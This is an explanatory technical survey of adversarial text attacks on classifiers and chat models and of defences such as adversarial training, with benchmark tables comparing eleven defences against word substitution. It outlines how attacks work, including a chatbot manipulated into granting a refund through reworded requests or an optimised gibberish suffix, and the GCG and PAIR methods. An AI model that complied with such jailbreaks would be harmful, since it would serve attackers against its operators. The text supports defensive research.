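# Baseline defences against adversarial text attacks and how to compare them fairly with adversarial training

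## Attacks on text, adversarial training and what a baseline is for

An adversarial text attack is a deliberate change to an input text, found by search, that makes a language model err or produce something it should refuse. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks against a model during training so that it learns to respond to them correctly. This takes a lot of compute. Simpler defences include extra training data, changes to the loss function, input filters and protective prompts. Researchers who propose a new defence compare it with some of these older or simpler methods, which are called its baselines. How much the comparison tells a reader depends heavily on how fairly the researchers treated the baselines.

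### Two kinds of target

A text classifier assigns one of a few labels to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) lists "folish", "fo0lish" (with a zero) and "silly" among the possible replacements for "foolish". A person would still understand a review containing any of them. A classifier that looks words up in a fixed dictionary has no entry for the misspelt forms. It represents them by the same "unknown" vector as any other string it lacks, so it loses part of the evidence that the review is negative. In one of the paper's examples, small changes to a few words, including "terrible" and "weak", changed the output of Amazon's commercial sentiment service from 100% negative to 89% positive.

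A chat model has no short list of labels, so the attacker instead tries to make it comply with requests that its developers trained it to decline. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, mention a customer-service chatbot that someone manipulates into giving a refund. If the bot declines the plain request, the attacker can reword it, perhaps as a story in which the refund has already been agreed. The attacker can also add an optimised suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) that a program selects because it makes a compliant reply more probable. The suffix usually looks like gibberish to a human reader.

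Attackers face different limits on classifiers and chat models. Attacks on classifiers require a minimum similarity between the original text and the altered one, because if a review's meaning changed, the classifier's new label might be right. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody inspects a chat model's inputs in this way, so an attacker gains little by making changes hard to notice. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead.

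Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. In between lies the grey-box case, where some part of the system, such as a filter, stays secret. Five attacks recur throughout the literature:

- TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to the prediction with near-synonyms. As Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe it, the attacker needs only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores.
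- TextBugger mixes spelling changes with word replacements, and exists in a white-box and a black-box version.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes its replacement words from a masked language model, which proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence. It too needs only output scores.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) optimises a suffix against a chat model. It needs the weights, although suffixes found on open models have also worked on closed ones.
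- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies, and needs nothing except those replies.

Undefended classifiers do badly under attack. In Jin and colleagues' test, BERT, the pretrained model that most of the classifier studies build on, labelled 90.9% of a sample of IMDB film reviews correctly, but only 13.6% after TextFooler had changed about 6% of the words. BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% with fewer than half as many queries.

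### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from work on images by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for model weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done its worst to each input:

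$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights of the model $f_\theta$, $x$ is a text from the data $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is its correct label. The outer minimum is the training, and the inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ the most.

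For images, $X$ is the picture itself and $\delta$ a slight change to its pixels. Words allow no slight changes of that kind, since nothing lies halfway between "foolish" and "silly". One way round this is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, and this is how Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, set up the problem; $X$ in the formula is then the matrix of embeddings. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs here. One step reads

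$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right),\qquad g(\delta_t)=\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

The gradient $g$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The step moves a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back to the edge of the permitted region if it has left it. (The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the ordinary length of the matrix written out as one long vector.)

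As a made-up example in two dimensions, let $\epsilon=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and let the current perturbation be (0.9, 0) and the gradient (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the step adds (0.3, 0.4) and gives (1.2, 0.4). That vector has length 1.26, which exceeds $\epsilon$, so the projection shrinks it to about (0.95, 0.32).

An embedding-space perturbation need not correspond to any text. Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one confined to real text because it can make changes that no rewording could produce. That claim seems too strong, because if $\epsilon$ is small, replacing a word can move the embedding further than the bound allows, and the model then never trains against that replacement. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, report a related suspicion that such perturbations may represent real adversarial texts poorly. The alternative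 is to run the inner attack on actual words, which is slower and, for classifiers, usually requires a synonym set, the list of replacement words that the defender prepares for.

The objective is slightly different for chat models because there is no single correct label. *MixAT* (2025) gives a common version with three terms. The first lowers the probability of the harmful reply to an attacked request, the second raises the probability of a safe reply, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour on harmless data. Without a term like the third, a model can drift towards refusing everything.

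### What the inner steps cost

Training a neural network uses forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a specific task, needs one backward pass per example to update the weights. Adversarial training with $T$ inner steps needs $T$ backward passes to build the perturbation and one to update the weights, or $T+1$ in total. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) gives the total for $N$ examples and $E$ epochs (complete runs through the data) as $NE(T+1)$. With 25,000 reviews and three epochs, ordinary fine-tuning takes 75,000 backward passes, adversarial training with ten inner steps takes 825,000, and the single-step version the paper proposes takes 150,000.

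All of this work happens before anyone uses the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an adversarially trained model then runs exactly like any other.

The $T+1$ count has exceptions. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the input can also compute the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, and *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses one pass for both. It trains on each batch several times in a row and reduces the number of epochs to match, so total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. FreeLB accumulates the weight gradients from all $K$ inner steps and updates the weights once at the end, so it uses $K$ passes instead of $K+1$.

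Counting passes gives a reasonable first estimate of the computation needed, but a poor final one, because some passes need more computation than others. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a variant of adversarial training that perturbs a model's hidden layers. They estimate that eight inner steps account for about two-thirds of the floating-point operations (FLOPs), whereas counting passes would suggest eight-ninths. The share is probably lower because an inner step can skip the gradients for the weights, and because their objective also trains on the unattacked text, which adds work outside the inner attack.

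The compute needed for adversarial training on images is no guide to the compute needed when the inner attack searches over real tokens against a chat model. Jain and colleagues observe that strong adversarial training on images uses fewer than ten gradient steps per update, whereas a single GCG suffix can take hours to find on several GPUs.

### Four measurements on a toy test set

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the four numbers that most classifier studies report. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still labels correctly after an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, and query count is the average number of times the attacker calls the model.

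Suppose an attacker tests two hypothetical classifiers on the same 100 texts. For each classifier, the attacker skips the texts it already gets wrong, uses 200 queries on each successful attack and stops after 500 queries on each of the remaining texts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 80 |
| Of these, changed by the attack | 60 | 50 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
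| Accuracy under attack | 30% | 30% |
| Attack success rate | 60/90 = 66.7% | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Queries per attempted attack | 300 | 312.5 |
| Queries per successful attack | 200 | 200 |

Model B withstands the attack on the same number of texts as Model A and makes twice as many mistakes when there is no attack. It appears more robust by attack success rate and queries per attempt only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Attack success rate therefore means little without clean accuracy. The last two rows differ because papers average query counts differently. Li and colleagues average over the attacker's queries in general, while Wang and Lin average over those needed for a success.

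Small test sets add noise. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two defences whose scores differ by ten percentage points on a test set of that size may be equally good.

Attack success is harder to measure on chat models because each reply has to be judged a success or a failure, usually by another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such judges against human labels and found that, on the unusual text that attacks and attacked models produce, they did no better than chance on average. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) add that a criterion can be precise but useless, such as counting an attack as successful if the reply contains the word "hibiscus". The success rate also depends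 on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently works one time in ten, an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds 88% of the time, and either 10% or 88% could be reported as the same model's attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such figures to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

For the same reason, clean accuracy needs a substitute. Researchers use scores on general ability tests and the over-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests.

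### What a baseline has to rule out

In this literature, "baseline" sometimes means the undefended model, which shows how effective attacks are without a defence. More often it means another defence used for comparison. Jain and colleagues use it in the second sense, for existing methods that they adapted directly to chat models without trying to invent better ones.

In either sense a baseline works as an experimental control, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says of machine learning generally. If a new defence scores higher than its rival, the new idea is one possible explanation, and the baseline has to make other explanations unlikely.

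The gain from adversarial training may come partly from extra computation. A method with ten inner steps makes eleven times as many backward passes as the fine-tuned model it is compared with. To credit the inner attack with the gain, we would need to know how much the same amount of computation helps when used for longer training, a larger model or more augmented data. It may help very little, in which case the paper can report that result.

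The rival method may also have been tuned too little. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes a series of published improvements that were first credited to new network designs but that later work traced to better hyperparameters (the settings that developers fix before training). *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that baselines become weak when researchers select them by a different procedure from the one they use for their own model. Adversarial training has suffered from too little tuning. When Li and colleagues raised the bound $\epsilon$ in PGD training from 0.01, a typical value in earlier work, to 0.1, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 43.6%. A new defence that scored 35% would have outperformed adversarial training only at the lower setting.

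The attack can also differ in strength from one row of a table to the next, even when its name stays the same. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, finds that papers run the same nominal attack with different helper models, query budgets and judges. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only smaller details such as the chat template, the filter on permitted tokens and the numerical precision. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% without a system message. A paper that copied the result for a competing defence from elsewhere and measured its own under slightly different settings could therefore report a gain of 14 points even if its defence had no effect.

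An attack can also be weak against one particular defence. Some defences stall the optimiser that searches for attacks but leave the model as vulnerable as before, and only an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, reveals this. Other defences gain an unfair advantage from their training data. A classifier may have trained on the same synonym set that the attacker draws from, which Li and colleagues ruled out in their benchmark. A chat model may have trained on requests from the dataset later used to test it, and Beyer and colleagues found that this makes it look more robust than it is.

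### Where defences act and when they cost

Baselines differ in the part of the system they change, and this largely settles who pays for them and when.

| Where it acts | Example | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adversarial data augmentation: attack the model in advance and add the altered texts with their correct labels | Training, mostly in the search for attacks |
| Loss | Label smoothing: reward slightly less than full certainty in the correct label | Training, almost nothing |
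| Architecture | Interval bound propagation: carry the range of all permitted word changes through each layer and train on the worst case | Training, with methods that depend on the network's structure |
| Input | Perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable; paraphraser, which rewrites the request | Every use |
| Prompt | Protective prefix: a fixed addition to every request | Once to optimise it, then a few extra tokens at every use |
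| Output | Response filter: a check on the reply before the user sees it | Every use |

Adversarial training is one of the methods that add no computation when the model is used. It changes both the training data and the loss, because it generates new attacked inputs at every training step. Some other methods are harder to classify. Randomised smoothing, for example, makes many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the model's predictions for them. It therefore acts on the input and multiplies the number of forward passes at every use, but it often needs special training too.

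The defences in the table also differ in whether they are certified or empirical, and in whether they need a synonym set in advance. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the answer, whereas an empirical defence has only withstood the attacks that someone tried. Needing a synonym set in advance matters because a real attacker can use substitutions that are not in it.

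Comparing a defence that adds compute during training with one that adds it at each query requires an estimate of how many queries the model will handle. If adversarial training adds 1,000 GPU-hours once and a paraphraser adds one GPU-second per query, the two add equal compute after 3.6 million queries. A busy public service could pass that point within days, while a research group testing both methods on a few hundred prompts would use only a few minutes of GPU time on the paraphraser.

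## Eleven defences against word substitution in one benchmark

By 2021 researchers had proposed about a dozen defences for text classifiers against word substitution, but each group had tested its own method in its own way. Li and colleagues tested ten existing defences and one of their own on the same model, BERT, against the same three attacks. BERT is far smaller than current language models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The benchmark is still the natural reference point for later comparisons because the ranking of the defences depended heavily on what the attacker and defender were allowed to know and do.

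### Why earlier results could not be compared

Published tests differed in where the attacker got its synonyms, how many words it could change and how often it could query the model. Most defences had also faced very few attacks. For example, Li and Qiu (2020) reported that TAVAT, a variant of FreeLB, raised accuracy under TextFooler on the IMDB film reviews by 2.2 points, from 13.6% to 15.8%. In the benchmark, it gains 17.9 points against the same attack on the same dataset. One likely reason is that TextFooler changed 17.3% of the words on average in Li and Qiu's test, whereas the benchmark stopped it at 10%. Li and Qiu's figures for undefended BERT also match those that Jin and colleagues had published with TextFooler, so Li and Qiu probably copied those figures and ran only their own model.

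Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, found a worse problem. Some researchers attacked an undefended model once, saved the altered texts and tested every defence on that fixed set, while others attacked each defended model afresh. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out which method they had used. To measure the difference, they fine-tuned BERT on IMDB again with a new random seed and no defence. Accuracy on the fixed set of TextFooler texts rose from 3.5% to 76.6%, but when TextFooler attacked the new model directly, accuracy was 1.6%. A defence can therefore appear to produce a large gain on a fixed set when a change of seed alone would have done the same.

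### Four limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues used IMDB and AG News, a set of short news texts in four topic categories. They attacked every model afresh and imposed four limits:

- **Similarity.** A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and the altered text into vectors. The cosine similarity of the two vectors must be at least 0.84.
- **Synonyms.** The attacker may consider at most 50 replacements per word.
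- **Words changed.** The attacker may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. For texts of average length (44 and 208 words), that allows about 13 and 20 changes.
- **Queries.** The attacker may query the model at most 50 times the number of words in the text, or 2,200 and 10,400 times for texts of average length.

They set these numbers partly by experiment. They ran five attacks on undefended BERT with increasing numbers of synonyms per word and settled on 50 because accuracy hardly fell beyond that point. They chose the share of changeable words in a similar way. They left out genetic algorithms and other attacks that search over combinations of replacements because these were slow and did poorly within the query limit.

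The query limit probably had little effect on the attacks kept in the benchmark. These attacks work greedily and replace each word at most once, so trying every synonym at every position takes roughly as many queries as the limit allows. In practice they used far fewer. TextFooler, for example, averaged 317 queries per text against undefended BERT on AG News.

The limit on changed words matters more. Li and colleagues introduced it partly because they thought no defence could cope with an attacker who may alter every word. The limit is also reasonable because the original label may no longer be right after heavy rewriting. In one of Si and colleagues' tests, PWWS, another synonym-substitution attack, replaced 60% of the words in the reviews on average. Still, the benchmark's accuracies apply to an attacker who keeps to the limit, and they would be lower without it.

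### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial data augmentation starts with a normally fine-tuned model. The defender attacks this model on its training texts and keeps the altered texts that changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The defender then gives these texts their original labels and trains a new model on the original and altered texts together.

Augmentation covers very little of what an attacker could do. If just ten words in a text have five possible replacements each, the text has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million, and augmentation typically adds one or a few of them. Si and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by blending pairs of training examples, a technique known as mixup. Li and colleagues list the resulting method as MixADA. For two examples with representations $x_i$ and $x_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, it creates a new one:

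$$\hat{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \hat{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Either example may be an original or an attacked text. Words can't be averaged, so the blending happens in one of BERT's upper layers, where the text is represented as vectors. With $\lambda=0.7$, a blend of a positive and a negative review gets the label "70% positive, 30% negative". The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the error on these blends.

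This worked well in Si and colleagues' own tests. On IMDB under TextFooler, RoBERTa (a later relative of BERT) kept 6.4% accuracy without a defence, 12.5% with augmentation and 51.8% with both augmentation and blending. The figures for BERT were 1.6%, 3.1% and 17.4%.

### Perturbing the embeddings

PGD training and FreeLB both search for a damaging perturbation in embedding space, as described earlier, and need no synonyms. PGD takes $K$ steps and trains on the perturbation it ends with. FreeLB trains on the perturbations it passes through along the way:

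$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\max_{\delta_t\in\mathcal{I}_t}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{I}_t$ is the region that the search can reach in $t$ steps from its random starting point without exceeding the bound $\epsilon$. The effect resembles training on a batch $K$ times as large. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and they used only two or three steps on the standard language-understanding tasks. They measured robustness in embedding space and did not attack any real text.

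Li and Qiu made two changes to FreeLB. Where FreeLB starts each search from random noise, TAVAT also stores a perturbation for every word in the vocabulary, starts from it and saves the updated version for the next time the word occurs. The reasoning is that a shift which does damage to "terrible" in one review will probably do damage in another. The other change concerns the size of the perturbation. FreeLB bounds it for the text as a whole, while TAVAT also scales the perturbation $\eta^i$ of each token by

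$$n^i=\frac{\|\eta^i\|}{\max_j\|\eta^j\|}$$

The token with the largest perturbation has a factor of 1, and a token with a perturbation half as large has a factor of 0.5. The search therefore concentrates on the words that affect the prediction most.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, took a different route and added two terms to the training objective. Both use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

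$$\max\; I(T;Y)-\beta n\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(T_i;X_i)+\alpha\sum_{r\in R}I(Z;T_r)$$

$X_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ words, $T_i$ is the vector that represents it, $T$ is all of these vectors together, $Y$ is the label, and $Z$ represents the whole text. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the added terms. The first term corresponds to ordinary training, which aims to make the representation predictive of the label. The second discourages the model from keeping more information about each exact word than the task requires, which should give an attacker less to exploit.

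The third term ties the representation of the whole text to a set $R$ of stable words. To find them, the method computes the gradient of the loss at each word, ranks the words by gradient size and keeps a middle band, for example from the 50th to the 80th percentile. It excludes words above the band because they are the easiest for an attacker to exploit, and words below it, often punctuation and function words, because they carry little information.

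Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the performance gap between clean and attacked texts. The bound falls as the word vectors contain less information about the words, which supports the second term. The bound also contains a constant that training does not reduce, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

### Training over the region that synonyms span

A ball in embedding space extends equally in every direction, but an attacker who substitutes words can only move towards particular words. DNE and ASCC use a synonym set to make the region fit those substitutions more closely.

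Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, take a word and its synonyms, $\mathcal{S}(x_i)$, and consider every weighted average of their embeddings:

$$\nu(x_i)=\sum_{x_j\in\mathcal{S}(x_i)}\beta_j\,\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad \beta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\beta_j=1$$

These averages form the convex hull of the embeddings. As a made-up example in two dimensions, let "foolish" lie at (0, 0), "silly" at (1, 0) and "daft" at (0, 1). The hull is the triangle between them, and the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give the point (0.5, 0.3), which does not correspond to a word.

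DNE draws the weights at random, adjusts them by gradient steps towards points with a higher loss and trains on every point it visits. During training the region also includes synonyms of synonyms, because when the model is in use, DNE averages its predictions over several random points around each word it receives. If an attacker has already replaced "foolish" with "silly", those points lie around "silly". In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on IMDB, DNE kept 75.4% accuracy under a genetic attack. Removing the synonyms of synonyms lowered accuracy by 45.0 points, removing the gradient search by 34.6 and removing the averaging by 9.4.

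ASCC, from Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, searches the convex hull too. It obtains the weights $w_{ij}$ from a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The search can then follow the gradient freely and never has to project its result back into the region. The worst point in the hull may, however, be a blend of five synonyms that no attacker could type. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss $L$ that the inner attack tries to raise:

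$$\max_{w}\;L-\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(w_i),\qquad H(w_i)=-\sum_j w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when all the weight lies on one word, so the penalty steers the search towards real substitutions. In one test, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. The outer training minimises error on the clean text plus a measure of how far the perturbation shifts the model's prediction.

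### Results on AG News and IMDB

Li and colleagues used the original papers' hyperparameters for the existing defences. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and accuracy under attack on 1,000 random texts from each set. Besides the methods above, they included SAFER and RanMASK, two forms of randomised smoothing. All figures are percentages.

| AG News | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
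|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
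| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |

| IMDB | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
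| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++, the new method, is clearly ahead of the other defences under TextFooler and TextBugger on AG News. Under TextFooler, it leads the runner-up, plain augmentation, by 12.9 points. Augmentation is one of the oldest methods in the table. Li and colleagues report a lead of 13.6 points, but that is the lead over RanMASK.

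Under BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK comes first and FreeLB++ seventh, behind ordinary FreeLB. Much of this ranking is probably noise, because nine of the eleven defences score between 39% and 45%, and with 1,000 texts, a score near 42% has a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either way. PGD, in what seems to be the same version, also scores 24.8% under TextFooler in this table but 21.8% in a later experiment in the same paper. It is safer to conclude that FreeLB++ has no advantage over most of the other defences against BERT-Attack than that it is worse.

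The more elaborate variants add little to the methods they extend. MixADA never beats plain augmentation by more than 0.2 points, although Si and colleagues had reported large gains. TAVAT is always within 2.5 points of FreeLB. InfoBERT roughly matches FreeLB on AG News and is about ten points worse on IMDB. Li and colleagues reused published settings, so some of these methods might have done better with new tuning. Si and colleagues, for example, had searched for the best amount of augmented data in their own experiments.

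The better defence also depends on the dataset. Under TextFooler, augmentation beats FreeLB by 7.0 points on AG News but loses to it by 10.4 on IMDB. IMDB reviews are almost five times as long as AG News texts, so the attacked texts that augmentation adds cover a much smaller share of the possible versions of each review.

### How FreeLB became FreeLB++, and what it costs

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the bound on the perturbation and with more steps. Each step has length $\alpha$, so if we ignore the small random start, the perturbation after $t$ steps satisfies

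$$\|\delta_t\|\le\|\delta_{t-1}\|+\alpha\le\dots\le t\alpha$$

The number of steps determines how far the search can go when the perturbation has no bound. If the bound is smaller than $\alpha$, a single step can overshoot it, and further steps mostly move the perturbation around the edge of a very small region.

When Li and colleagues removed the bound on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB and from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD. A bound of 1 gave the same results as no bound. Without the bound, the two methods are about equal under TextFooler, and PGD is slightly ahead under BERT-Attack (45.3% against 42.5%). This suggests that the size of the region matters more than FreeLB's averaging over intermediate steps. The main table lists PGD only with its small bound, at 24.8%, which makes it look far worse than FreeLB++.

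The remaining gain, from 45.8% to 51.5%, probably comes from taking more steps. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and at ten for the unbounded PGD. Beyond the peak both measures fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the perturbed examples by then differ too much from the original text to teach the model anything useful. In the main comparison they used 30 steps on AG News and ten on IMDB. (They call these numbers the "step size", but their plots show that they mean the number of steps.)

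FreeLB++ needs 30 forward and backward passes per batch on AG News and ten on IMDB, at one per step, whereas the original FreeLB needed two or three. Li and colleagues report no training time for any of the defences, so their tables cannot show how much smaller FreeLB++'s lead would be if a less compute-intensive method had been given the same compute.

Augmentation may not take much less compute than FreeLB++. AG News has roughly 112,000 training texts, so attacking all of them at 317 queries each would take about 36 million forward passes. Three epochs of FreeLB++ would take about 10 million forward passes and as many backward passes, equivalent to some 30 million forward passes if a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward one. A defender can choose to attack only part of the training set, which reduces the compute for augmentation proportionally. If a comparison reports neither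 the number of attacked texts nor the training time, readers cannot tell which method used more compute.

### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

DNE and ASCC looked much stronger when they first appeared. On IMDB, Dong and colleagues reported 79.0% accuracy under a genetic attack for an LSTM (an older type of network) trained with ASCC, compared with 20.1% for one trained with perturbations in a ball. In the benchmark, FreeLB, which perturbs within a ball, beats ASCC, which uses a convex hull, on IMDB under all three attacks. The two studies used different models and attacks, but a simpler explanation may be that a defence had trained on the same synonyms the attack used. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, took DNE's synonym set from the paper that introduced the genetic attack they tested against.

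Li and colleagues gave the attackers and defenders different synonym lists. The attackers' list came from word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to separate synonyms from merely related words, and the defenders' list came from standard GloVe vectors. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, which included 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words. The share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders had prepared for would be more useful, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

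They then repeated the AG News test with a shared list:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |

With the shared list, DNE's accuracy under TextFooler rises by 16.2 points, which moves it from below FreeLB (31.6%) to above augmentation (38.6%) with no change to the method. Clean accuracy falls slightly, by 0.5 points for DNE and 0.9 for ASCC.

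A shared list is sometimes reasonable. For example, testing a certified defence on the substitutions its proof covers checks its guarantee. In general, though, Li and colleagues recommend reporting results under the assumption that the attacker's list is unknown. Reporting both figures, as they did here, is more informative, because the difference between them shows how much a defence relies on the list.

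### Knowing the attack

Augmentation has a related advantage that the benchmark does not remove. It trains on texts generated by a specific attack, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the other defences lack this knowledge. They do not say which attack or attacks they used. If they used TextFooler, augmentation had already trained on the attack under which it scored 38.6%, whereas FreeLB, which scored 31.6%, had not. FreeLB++ may have benefited a little too, since Li and colleagues tuned its number of steps on development data and plotted the effect under the same three attacks.

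Training a model on the attack used to test it does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. When Si and colleagues did this, augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler by 19 points for RoBERTa on AG News but by only 1.4 points for BERT on IMDB.

It is harder to establish how much protection carries over to a different attack. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) trained BERT on one word-substitution attack, A2T, and tested it on texts that had fooled an undefended BERT. On short film reviews, it classified 65.9% of the A2T texts correctly, 57.6% of the TextFooler texts and 32.0% of those from BAE, which takes its replacements from a masked language model. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the TextFooler texts correctly. But these are fixed sets made against another model, and a retrained BERT with no defence scored 76.6% on such a set in Si and colleagues' work.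 The figures therefore overstate the model's robustness, although the drop from one attack to another may still be real.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked each trained model directly. They studied models that give a text a score, such as search rankers and the reward models that developers use to train chat models. An attack on a reward model succeeds if the altered version of a worse reply scores higher than the better reply, so no judge is needed to check success. The attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 candidates. They chose this large budget because smaller ones made models look more robust than they were. The table gives attack success rates for their reward models, so lower is better. In the last column, the attacker inserts an unrelated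 sentence into the better reply and succeeds if the score goes up.

| Training method | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Swaps proposed by a masked language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD on embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
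| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined, all four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

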